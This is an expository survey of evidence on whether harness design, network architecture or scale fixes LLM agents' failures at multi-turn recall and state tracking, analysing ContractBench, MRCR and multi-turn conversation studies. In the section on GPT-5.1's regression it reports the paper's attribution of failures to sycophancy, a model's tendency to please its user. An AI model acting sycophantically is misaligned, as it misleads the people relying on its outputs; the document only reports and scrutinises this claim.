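# Whether architecture or scale is the remedy for LLM agents' failures at multi-turn recall and state tracking

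## What is in dispute and what the terms mean

An agent is a large language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, a booking system or a computer's command line, and uses the results to choose its next call. Agents often make mistakes because they lose track of information. For example, an agent may garble a detail that a tool returned ten steps earlier, or act on facts that have since changed. Some researchers expect these errors to disappear as models get larger and developers train them better. Others hold that certain errors will remain until the architecture changes, though they do not all mean the same thing by "architecture".

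Multi-turn recall means reproducing or correctly using, in a later turn, information that appeared in an earlier one. For example, an agent might ask a storage service for a file, get back a web address for downloading it, and have to write out that address several messages later. The address contains a signature, a long string of characters that the service checks, so changing a single character makes the address useless. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on a task like this with an address of 8,192 bytes, or about 8,000 characters, and no model passed.

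State tracking, by contrast, means working out the current condition of something after a sequence of changes to it. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated booking system and a fictional traveller who needs a train to a conference, a hotel and a way home. She already has a ticket home, but a new timetable leaves her four minutes to change trains where her travel rules require twelve, so the agent has to rebook it. In one version of the task, a notice moves the conference a day earlier after the agent starts searching. In another, the system answers the request for an outbound ticket with "submitted" and no confirmation, so the ticket may or may not exist. A real trip could easily involve all three problems, and the agent would still have to finish with exactly one valid ticket each way.

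The fifteen freely downloadable models that Zhu and colleagues ran coped poorly with such changes. A correction partway through turned success into failure in 52 of 360 model-task pairings, and failure into success in 20. Each pairing ran only once per version, so chance accounts for some of both. Unconfirmed operations did more harm. Across twelve tasks, agents succeeded in 70 of 180 runs when the system gave a clear answer, and in 14 of 180 when the answer was ambiguous and the operation had not gone through. Most agents given the ambiguous answer never found out what had happened, although the booking task, for example, supplied a tool that lists every ticket held.

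Faithful copying would fix only the failure of recall. The web address never changes, and the right answer appears verbatim in the conversation. The valid booking, by contrast, depends on several messages, so an agent that reproduces the original conference date exactly will book the wrong train. *TurnFlow* (2026), another benchmark, includes an anniversary dinner for which two of the guests' restrictions stop applying partway through the conversation. A model that keeps applying every restriction plans the wrong meal.

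Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call the typical error stale binding, an answer that gives an old value of the right variable while the new value is still in the context. They repeatedly reassigned a variable in prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers were old values. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested several instructions telling models to forget earlier values, and they had little effect on most models.

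### How an agent works from turn to turn

The program that runs the steps is separate from the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

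Engineers use "harness", in the broad sense, for all the software around a language model, including whatever runs its tools, manages what it reads, and stores its files or memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single agreed definition and that some authors prefer "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run starts.

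Sources also define "turn" differently. Bolin counts a turn from the user's message to the agent's closing reply, with any number of tool calls in between. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) uses the word for each call to the model. The second definition suits this subject better, because an agent can lose a web address between two tool calls as easily as between two messages from the user.

A model's context window is the text it can read at once when it produces its next token. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits text before a model processes it. The window must hold the instructions, tool definitions, the history so far and the response in progress. The largest windows on the market hold about a million tokens, which may not be enough for an agent that makes several hundred tool calls.

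A standard language model keeps nothing between calls. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that relies on attention. For each new token, the network computes a weight for every token in the window and draws information mainly from those with high weights. Its parameters, often billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. Its internal activations change with the text, but as *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) explains, an ordinary transformer discards them once it has produced its output. Only the window can carry information from earlier turns, so if an agent appears to remember something from one, the harness has sent it again. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) contrast this reliance on the window with recurrent networks, which carry an internal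 memory from each token to the next.

Providers do store some computation between calls, a practice they call prompt caching. The stored results can be reused only where a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an old one, so caching saves time and money but adds no memory. Compaction matters more. When the history passes a set length, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version, and the model continues from that. Part of this version is now an encrypted item that the user cannot read, but the harness still has to send it with the next request. Compaction loses detail, and OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, that a compaction can leave out why an attempted fix failed. A summary would be unlikely to preserve eight thousand arbitrary characters.

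An agent may fail because the information has left the context window, or it may fail while the information is still there. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied it to cases where the model had answered with an old value. On average, the classifier gave the current value a probability above 80% in both models. The models still represented the update internally but failed to select it, so more storage would not have helped.

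### The remedies on offer

In this debate, scaling means building a model with more parameters and training it on more data with more computing power, since the three usually grow together.

Training can also change while model size stays the same. A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training follows, and includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Developers can redo post-training without changing the base model. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 share one base model and differ only in post-training.

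More reasoning at run time requires no training. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. The text stays in the context window, so the model can use it as a scratchpad. Rezaee and colleagues tested this by describing three people in a line who repeatedly swap places, then asking which side of one person another was on. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. When told to write out its reasoning, it was right 84% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model of the same period, was right every time without that instruction. This is a small, early example of a better model making the workaround unnecessary.

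A deeper change is to alter the network itself. *StateLoop* (2026) starts from a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times, and gives each token a separate state that the network updates on every pass. That state helps with computation within one call but does not by itself carry anything to the next turn. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) aims to carry information across turns. It keeps a state, a fixed-size list of numbers, beside the token context and updates it with each new observation, so that information that has dropped out of the window can still influence a later answer. How well an old observation survives depends on the size of the state, the training, and interference from later observations. This kind of memory is probably better suited to tracking which booking is valid than to reproducing a long web address exactly.

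The remaining option is to change the harness and leave the model as it is. For the web address, Wang and colleagues propose a handle. The harness stores the address and shows the model a short name for it. When the model writes the short name into a tool call, the harness substitutes the full address, so the model never has to copy it. They trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run several programs at once. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows. A handle does little for the traveller, because her agent has trouble knowing which ticket counts. She needs a harness that keeps an up-to-date list of bookings and shows it to the model.

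### Two meanings of "architecture"

Writers use "architecture" both for the design of the network (its layers, attention, recurrence and experts) and for the design of the harness. Rezaee and colleagues mean the network when they suggest that the transformer architecture may be inadequate for consistent state tracking, and they name training on text alone as the alternative cause. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* uses the word for the harness in its section "Agentic AI Architecture", which is entirely about how a client program assembles messages and tool results for a model.

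*CONTRACTBENCH* uses both meanings of "architecture" in a single paragraph, where Wang and colleagues write that scale and post-training alone cannot address some failures. As evidence they cite the scores of two mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and the score of zero on multi-turn recall, which they elsewhere describe as a limit on how exactly the context window preserves bytes. The claim and the evidence both concern networks, but the one architectural change they name is the handle, which does not change the network.

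The claim that architecture is the remedy is much stronger on one reading than on the other. If architecture means the harness, the claim is fairly modest, and plenty of people who expect great things from larger models would still rather have software than a neural network copy a signed web address. If it means the network, the claim is a forecast that transformers will go on failing at certain tasks however much their developers spend on them. A working handle that stands in for the address is good evidence for the modest claim but not for the forecast. If anything, it makes the forecast matter less, because a simple software fix removes one reason to replace the network.

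The disputed claim is that some failures of multi-turn recall and state tracking will persist through any increase in scale or change in post-training, and that removing them requires a change of architecture, in one sense or the other. The opposing view is that these failures are shrinking with each generation of models. On this view, a task that every current model fails shows only how far training has come, and a later model will pass it.

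Large gains on MRCR, a standard test of recall, support the opposing view. As Chroma, a database company, describes the test, a model must give the answer to one particular request among several near-identical ones hidden in a long conversation. On the version with eight such requests and between 512,000 and a million tokens of text, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026, according to the blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). By September OpenAI was reporting 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, a programmer's commentary on the launch, thought OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting difficulties with long contexts.

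State tracking looks less settled. On a simple test with 256 earlier values of one variable, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 attempts, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right, as those who favor scale would predict. But when Guo and colleagues moved to simulated warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. They conclude that scale "postpones the failure without changing its nature." Much of the dispute is about whether a failure that keeps reappearing in longer and harder histories is a permanent limit or a problem that more scale would eventually solve.

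### Telling the remedies apart

Comparing scores across model generations cannot show whether architecture or scale caused an improvement, because a new release changes many things at once. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to advances in pre-training (the initial training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment, and launched it alongside changes to the Codex harness. An experiment that changes only one factor would be more informative.

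The harness is the easiest to isolate, since anyone with access to a model can put different software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports such a comparison on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, but the other 37 points did come from the change of harness.

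Guo and colleagues put the same questions to the same two models but replaced the long log with a snapshot of the resulting state, and both models answered all 40 correctly. The models could read the state but could not reliably rebuild it from the log. Longer reasoning, a different network or a harness that keeps the snapshot up to date might each solve this problem, so the comparison does not show which remedy is right.

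The natural way to test post-training is to compare a base model with its post-trained version, or two post-trained versions of one base. For scale, it is to compare different sizes of one model family trained by the same recipe. Testing a network design fairly is the most expensive, because someone has to train two networks with the same data and about the same number of parameters, then run both in the same harness. Companies that keep their models closed seldom publish enough for outsiders to do any of this. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not place the leading commercial models on their chart of size against performance because the developers do not disclose parameter counts.

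Even a clean result needs careful interpretation, because a remedy that works may not show what caused the failure. In one illustration from Wang and colleagues, the signed part of a web address is 256 characters long, but the agent's tool accepts only 200. A model that copies every character correctly still fails because the tool cuts the address short. Using a short handle in place of the address solves the problem and a larger model cannot, but the fault is in the harness.

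## ContractBench, the study behind the claim

The claim that some failures call for a new architecture comes from an appendix to ContractBench, a benchmark of one fairly narrow skill. Online services often give an agent something it must hand back later, such as a signed download address, a login token or a one-time code, and set conditions on its use. A token may expire after thirty seconds, for instance, and a signed address must come back unaltered. Wang and colleagues call the item and its conditions an observation contract. An agent can break the contract by using the item too late (a validity failure) or by altering its characters (an integrity failure).

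They also prove that the two conditions are independent. An agent can submit the right or wrong characters, either in time or late, so meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. The proof covers only the conditions, so the experiments are needed to show whether a model's sense of time and its copying accuracy improve separately.

### How the tests work

Each of the 33 tasks imitates something real services do, such as limiting how often a program may call them, replacing an old login token, or splitting a long list into pages. A task consists of a description, the agent's instructions, a small server program and a program that checks the result. The agent sees only the instructions and the server's replies.

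Time runs on a virtual clock, so a slow network connection cannot make an agent late. In one task, the server hands over three download addresses that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the shortest-lived address finishes all three at 24 seconds, but one that leaves it until last reaches it at 16 seconds, after it has expired. The program checks the characters by comparing SHA-256 hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if a single byte of the original changes, so no person or language model has to judge the answers. Each failed run also gets one of fifteen labels, such as "expired before use" or "wrong value".

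Every task comes with a reference solution, a fixed procedure that passes it, so each task is solvable in principle. The researchers did not measure how well people do on these tasks.

Wang and colleagues ran 38 model variants three times on each of 33 tasks, or 99 runs per model. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero, so the three runs mostly repeat one another. Of the 733 model-task pairs they ran at least twice, 86.6% gave the same result every time. The effective sample is therefore closer to 33 than to 99, and one task is worth three percentage points, the full gap between the first- and second-place models.

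The benchmark also reproduces some faults of ordinary agent software. A tool may cut off an input that is too long, insert a line break into a long token, or rewrite some of the symbols in a web address or reorder its parts. A web page may also show link text that differs from the underlying address. The researchers can turn each fault on or off. In several of these cases, the model reads a plausible string and sends it on correctly, but the server receives something else. A ContractBench score therefore measures the model and the software around it together.

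### Scores by size and training

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate at 77.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 at about 75%. Each model had 99 runs, so its number of passes is almost the same as its percentage. Model names often include the number of parameters in billions, so 9B means nine billion.

| Model | Parameters | Passes out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not disclosed | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | not disclosed | 74 |
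| GPT-5 | not disclosed | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B, 17B active | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not disclosed | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not disclosed | 51 |
| GPT-5.1 | not disclosed | 48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31B | 37 |
| GPT-4o | not disclosed | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 23 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B, 37B active | 0 |

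Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models show the effect of size most clearly. They score 0% at 4B, 56.6% at 9B, 64.6% at 27B and 70.7% at 397B-A17B. Wang and colleagues call the jump between 4B and 9B a capability cliff. The 4B model could issue valid tool calls, but it gave up after one or two failed attempts, before returning anything. The larger models tried a second download program when the first one failed, waited out scheduled maintenance, and slowed down after hitting a limit on calls. The cliff seems to come mostly from differences in persistence, and we can learn little from the 4B model's score about how well it copies.

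Above the cliff, the gains from size are largely on tasks in which an agent has to carry information from step to step. The 27B model failed all three runs of each of three such tasks: the long-token task, one that requires assembling a web address from scattered pieces, and one that passes a session cookie along a chain of requests. The 397B model passed every run of the first and third tasks and two of three runs of the second, though it did slightly worse than the 27B model on a few other tasks. Within one model family, then, size reduced the kind of failure that scale is supposed to be unable to fix, although at shorter lengths than in the recall task. The comparison is imperfect because the 397B model is a mixture of experts and the 27B model is dense.

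The paper also reports conflicting scores for the 27B model. The main leaderboard lists 64 passes, or 64.6%, and the per-task results average 62%. Elsewhere the paper gives 76.5%, which would put the model above the 397B model and level with the best commercial ones. Scores within the family would then rise and then fall as model size increases, instead of rising steadily. The two lower figures come from itemised results and roughly agree, so they are the better ones to use.

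Other families do not show this cliff. Qwen 2.5, the previous generation, stayed at 0% up to 32B and reached only 23.2% at 72B. Scores for the French company Mistral's small models rose smoothly, from 6.1% at 3B to 19.2% at 8B and 28.3% at 14B. Google's Gemma 4 levelled off just below 40%. A 9B model from one family passed eight times as many runs as a 70B model from another. Size usually helps within a family, but across families the way a developer trains a model evidently matters more than its size.

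### What post-training adds and removes

Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn during post-training to keep to observation contracts. They call their comparison of base models with the instruction-tuned versions the cleanest evidence in the study. Every base model scored 0%, including Qwen 2.5 at every size from 1.5B to 72B and the Qwen 3.5 9B base model, whose tuned version scored 56.6%.

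The base models' scores of zero are weaker evidence of poor copying than they look. Every task in ContractBench requires tool calls, and a base model, which is trained only to continue text, has not been taught the format for making them. The base models produced ungrounded text, and the checking program labeled every run "other". A model that copies badly would score zero, but so would one that copies flawlessly and cannot call a tool. A fairer test would give a base model several worked examples of tool calls, or just ask it to continue a text that repeats a long string.

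Post-training isn't sufficient either. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 stayed at zero until 72B, so size was doing some of the work.

The evidence from OpenAI's models is better. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which reportedly share a base model, scored 70.7%, 48.5% and about 75%. Something OpenAI changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reduced the number of passing runs by 22 out of 99, and GPT-5.2 then passed slightly more than GPT-5 had. GPT-5.1's losses were largest on the tasks that test exact characters alone, where the average pass rate fell from 80% to 47%.

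The individual tasks are more revealing than the averages. Each cell below gives the number of passes out of three.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long web address | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Long token | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Web address in scattered pieces | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Signed download before it expires | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusing a tempting shortcut | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Transaction across several services | 0 | 3 | 3 |
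| Multi-turn recall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores on five tasks went from perfect to zero and back to perfect across the three releases. If those releases share a base model, their network design and parameter count did not change, and the difference in whether they could handle a very long web address came from post-training alone. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that transformers in general cannot copy text exactly, though they might all fail at some greater length.

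It is less clear why GPT-5.1 got worse. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please its user, and interprets the skill as a set of inhibitions, such as waiting before a retry and copying without rewording. This guess is reasonable and fits the extra failures, since 21 of GPT-5.1's 51 failures were labeled "wrong value" and 4 more "mutated token". But no experiment varied sycophancy, and outsiders cannot inspect what OpenAI changed.

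The regression is the study's most useful result for anyone running an agent. A company that upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have seen previously working downloads fail, unless its software stored long strings outside the model. This is a good argument for changing the harness, even if later models can copy any string, because a company cannot count on each new release to preserve every behavior of the last one.

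### Multi-turn recall and the other zeros

Every model scored zero on multi-turn recall, the task with the 8,192-byte web address. Wang and colleagues call this a universal floor and take it as evidence of an architectural limit.

All fourteen models in the per-task results also scored zero on three more tasks. One involves a distributed lock, a marker that lets only one program at a time change a shared resource. Another involves certificate pinning, in which a program must refuse any server that lacks one particular identity certificate. The third involves event sourcing, in which a service stores a list of changes and programs work out the current state from that list. Event sourcing is close to state tracking, so it would be a natural example of a permanent weakness there, but the appendix doesn't discuss it. If a zero for every model is enough to establish an architectural limit, then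 all four tasks establish one, including the lock task.

The saga task shows how risky the inference is. A saga is a transaction across several services in which a failure partway through requires the program to undo the earlier operations. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and both of the larger Qwen 3.5 models failed every run. Without the two later GPT-5 releases and a single successful run by a Gemma model, this would have been the fifth task that every model failed. GPT-5.1 passed all three runs, though it reportedly has the same base model as GPT-5. The two later releases did worse than GPT-5 on a task about cancelling a family of login tokens. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each passed two runs out of three, and no other model in the per-task results passed any.

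The researchers did not expect the recall task to be the hardest. They graded it "hard", below "very hard" and "extreme", and the same as many tasks that the leading models pass every time. The other three tasks on which every model scored zero are all graded "extreme". So either the researchers found an unexpected weakness in every model, or the task is difficult in a way they did not intend.

### The argument in the appendix

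Under the heading "Hard limits remain architectural", Wang and colleagues give three pieces of evidence for their claim. The best open mixture-of-experts model comes within about seven points of the best commercial model. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scores zero. Every model fails certain tasks, notably multi-turn recall.

The closeness of the two leading scores is weak evidence about whether architecture or scale is the remedy. Anthropic does not disclose how it builds Claude, so comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B cannot isolate the effect of network design. The two models may also have similar scores because they are at similar points on a rising curve. GPT-4o passed 23 runs and GPT-5 passed 70, so progress does not appear to have stalled.

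DeepSeek-R1 probably scored zero because it had trouble calling tools. It failed all 33 tasks, including two that Llama-3.3-70B, the weakest of the other large models, passed on every run. A model that could use the tools at all would probably pass at least one task. The first release of R1, in January 2025, did not support tool calls, which DeepSeek added in a revision that May. The study lists the model's general name and its provider, Together, but no date or version. If it tested the earlier version, R1's score resembles those of the base models and is not evidence about whether reasoning helps an agent remember. Even if it tested the later version, failing every task would more likely reflect trouble with the tool format than a limit on reasoning.

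That leaves the universal zero on the recall task, which is the serious part of the argument.

### How accurate copying would have to be

A model writes a long string one token at a time, and the checking program accepts only a perfect copy. Random characters break into short tokens, so 8,192 characters might come to about 4,000 tokens. If a model copies each token correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is p⁴⁰⁰⁰.

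At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance of a perfect copy is about 2%. It rises to about 67% at 99.99% accuracy and about 96% at 99.999%. The first of these improvements, a tenfold reduction in errors, would go unnoticed in most conversations.

The zeros can therefore hide considerable skill. If the seven commercial models in the per-task results all had a 13% chance of passing the recall task, 21 failures in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. A model that miscopies one token in 2,000 has about that chance of passing, and a model with a tenth as many errors would pass about four times in five. The failures are also compatible with a pass rate above 13%, because runs at zero temperature mostly repeat one another and so provide fewer than 21 independent trials.

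Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model may lose its place where a string repeats, skip a section, or shorten the middle. If errors cluster in a few bad runs, more of the other runs are perfect, so the chance of success at a given average accuracy would be higher than the formula gives. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can improve steadily while still scoring zero on a pass-or-fail test of 8,192 characters, and that the improvement could go unnoticed until quite late.

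It is also compatible with a real limit. If accuracy per token stops improving at 99.9%, for example because attention cannot reliably tell apart thousands of similar positions, the model will always fail on long enough strings. A useful experiment would give the same model addresses of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 characters. Copying errors would make the pass rate fall smoothly with length, while a software limit would keep it high up to some length and then drop it to zero. Repeating the test on several sizes of one model family would show whether larger models can copy longer addresses at the same pass rate.

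### Other ways to fail the recall task

ContractBench classifies multi-turn recall as a hybrid task, meaning it combines a deadline with a requirement for exact characters. A model scores zero if it gets one character of the address wrong or if it sends a perfect copy after the deadline. The per-task results give pass rates without failure labels, so they don't distinguish these two failures.

An agent can also fail by reaching a limit on steps, time or output length. Every task has a budget of steps and virtual time, and a run has 600 seconds of real time in total. Writing the 4,000-token address at 50 tokens a second takes 80 seconds, which leaves time for several attempts unless the model also copies the address into its chain of thought. Limits on response length are a likelier problem. Programs that call language models often cap each response, commonly at 4,096 tokens. That cap would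 barely fit the address, and any reasoning beforehand would push the end of it over the limit. The benchmark's own cut-off fault, which trims long tool inputs, would have the same effect if the task uses it. In either case, no model of any size could pass, and the remedy would be to change one number in the harness.

The reference solution does not rule this out. It shows that the server accepts a correct address, but a script can hold the address in a variable and never has to write it out through a model's tool-call interface.

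The agents may be able to use the same trick. They work from a command line, where the successful ones switched between curl (a standard download program) and short Python scripts. An agent that saved the server's reply straight to a file could use the address later without writing any of it, in effect creating its own handle. If the recall task allows this, no model used the option, which is a planning failure that post-training could correct. If the address reaches the agent only as text in the conversation, the agent has to copy it at least once. The phrase "across conversation history" suggests that the address arrives only as text.

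A task may also be faulty. ContractBench uses Harbor's format for packaging agent tasks, and the Harbor team found faulty tasks while assembling Harbor-Index, a collection of very hard tasks. The team started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved no more than a third of the time. An automated audit cut these to 307, which people then checked. Roughly a third of the hardest candidates were broken. In one benchmark, the simulated events the agent was supposed to respond to never happened. In another, the checking program required specific wording that the instructions didn't mention.

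A reference solution would probably expose the first of these faults, because it would fail too. It would not expose the second, because whoever wrote it knew what the checker required. ContractBench's checks are stricter and simpler than most, which should make hidden requirements rarer. Still, if a third of its four universal zeros were broken, that would be one or two tasks. Multi-turn recall, whose zero the researchers' own grading did not predict, would be one of the tasks to suspect.

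Harbor also found that many ordinary failures come from running out of time. Of 1,232 failures that its reviewing model classed as honest, 444 were runs that ended without an answer. The same models also solved different tasks in two different harnesses. Of the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved in at least one harness, it solved only 42% in both, and for Gemini 3.1 the figure was 7%. Part of that difference is luck, since a model doesn't always repeat a success even in the same harness. Still, a score of zero in a single setup is weak evidence for a claim about all networks of a kind.

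Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute maintains, lists a version of ContractBench maintained by outside developers. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes its quality checks on outside submissions as "fairly minimal", so the listing is not an endorsement of the tasks.

### Hints, rate limits and the case for intervention

The paper also makes an argument for architectural change that concerns timing. Wang and colleagues took 42 of GPT-5.1's failed runs and had the model retry them with no hint, with a hint based on the correct failure label, and with a hint based on a wrong one. It passed 6 retries with no hint, 8 with the correct hint and 5 with the wrong hint. They report a gain of 7.1 percentage points for correct over wrong hints and conclude that the labels carry useful information.

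The gain is three runs. If neither kind of hint helped, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance more than 40% of the time. The labels may well help, since telling a model what it did wrong should have some value, but this experiment is too small to show that they do.

From the same 42 runs, ContractBench distinguishes copying failures, which it says hints can fix, from timing failures, which it says hints cannot fix and which call for "architectural intervention". The interventions it names are machine-readable expiry times and software that spaces out retries, both changes to the harness. The counts do not support the distinction. With the correct hint, the model fixed 4 of 19 "wrong value" failures and 2 of 9 "expired before use" failures, almost the same rate. Without any hint, it fixed 3 and 2, respectively. The observation that a rate-limit hint makes an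 agent retry even more aggressively comes from one run.

The paper's example of inverse scaling, in which more capable models do worse, also involves rate limits. The task requires an agent to wait when it receives a server message to slow down. The text gives pass rates of 80% for GPT-4o and 0% for GPT-5, but in the itemised results each passed one of three runs, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed none. Three runs cannot produce a pass rate of 80%, so that figure must come from other runs or be a mistake. In the itemised results, Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer overall, passed all three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 397B Qwen model passed two each, and the 27B Qwen model passed none. These results show inverse scaling only as a drop from one pass to none between GPT-5 and its later releases.

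Software that spaces out retries is sensible because it takes very little effort to add and helps any agent that forgets to wait. But Claude Opus 4.6 learned to wait without it, so the task is not evidence that the software is necessary.

### Which models the zeros describe

The study's newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.2, and its newest Anthropic model is Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 and describe that model as the company's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5. It is therefore the obvious next model to test to learn whether a bigger pre-training effort solves the recall task. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have followed it, but their gains on MRCR do not answer that question, because MRCR does not require a perfect copy of a random string.

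The zeros apply to the 38 models tested, in the set-up that the researchers used. A forecast about every future transformer would need other evidence. Testing a newer model would be cheap, since the whole evaluation cost about $200 in fees. Running the recall task on a current model, recording the output limits and saving the submitted address to compare with the original, would show whether the copy went wrong and, if so, where the first error occurred.

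## Tests of many models in conversation and memory tasks

ContractBench's recall task is extreme, since few people need a model to copy 8,000 random characters. Several research groups have tested many models on more ordinary work, such as following a request that arrives over several messages, keeping notes about a user, or reading a long log. Models of every size usually do worse on this work than when they get the same information at once. A flaw in their shared architecture could be the cause. Some of these tests can also show whether the gap shrinks with scale and better training.

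### Requests that arrive in pieces

The best-known test is in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which won a best paper award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). The researchers took problems that models can solve from a single message and split each one into pieces called shards. One school-level problem asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give the rate at which he makes snowballs, the rate at which they melt and the target. The researchers used a language model to split and reword the problems. They discarded any problem on which scores fell by more than a fifth when a single message listed all the shards,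 and checked the rest by hand.

The user in these conversations is also a language model, GPT-4o-mini. It has the whole problem and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best fits the last reply. A program grades each answer the tested model offers. The conversation ends when an answer is right or no shards remain, and the best answer counts. The tested model therefore gets several attempts, compared with one when the whole problem comes in a single message, but it isn't told that more details are coming.

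Laban and colleagues tested 15 models from eight developers on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. They ran each model ten times on each of about 100 problems per task, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower in conversation than when the whole problem came in one message. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93 to 46 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on arithmetic. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models given all the shards in a single message scored 95% as well as they did on the original problem.

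They divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over its ten runs at a problem, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, and a model's best and worst runs at the same problem were about 50 points apart. The split is partly a result of how the scores are calculated, since on a pass-or-fail problem a model that succeeds three times in ten gets the same aptitude score as one that always succeeds. Still, a model that sometimes solves a problem in conversation must be able to combine the pieces. If a hard limit of the network prevented this, the model should fail every time.

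Setting the temperature to zero to reduce randomness cut unreliability by 50 to 80% for single messages, but unreliability stayed at around 30 points in conversation. Even at that setting, a model's output can vary slightly, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Why early answers are not the same as forgetting

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the failure to models answering too soon. In the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first offered an answer during the first fifth of the turns scored 31 on average, compared with 64 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that tries to work out how long a job will take before it knows the rate has to make one up. The invented rate then stays in the conversation, and the model tends to patch its old answer when it should start again. By the last attempt, answers in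 four of the tasks were 20 to 300% longer than answers given when the whole task came in a single message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer.

Forgetting probably doesn't explain these failures. Most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens, so everything the user said in them was still in the context window. The researchers also split one set of complicated problems into two to eight pieces, and both models they tested this way, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, already did much worse with two pieces. If the models were losing old information, their performance should have fallen more steadily as the number of turns grew.

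An experiment with reminders better distinguishes between the two explanations. In one version, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every shard again. In another, the user repeated all earlier shards at each turn. The scores are averages over four tasks.

| How the model got the problem | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
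| List of shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One shard per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier shards repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered roughly half of GPT-4o's loss. If the model had only forgotten what the user said, the recap should have brought its score back to about 91. The remaining half of the loss probably comes from the other text in the conversation, which is mostly the model's own wrong answers. Repeating earlier shards at every turn helped less, though it is the more realistic repair because a harness can't identify the last message in advance.

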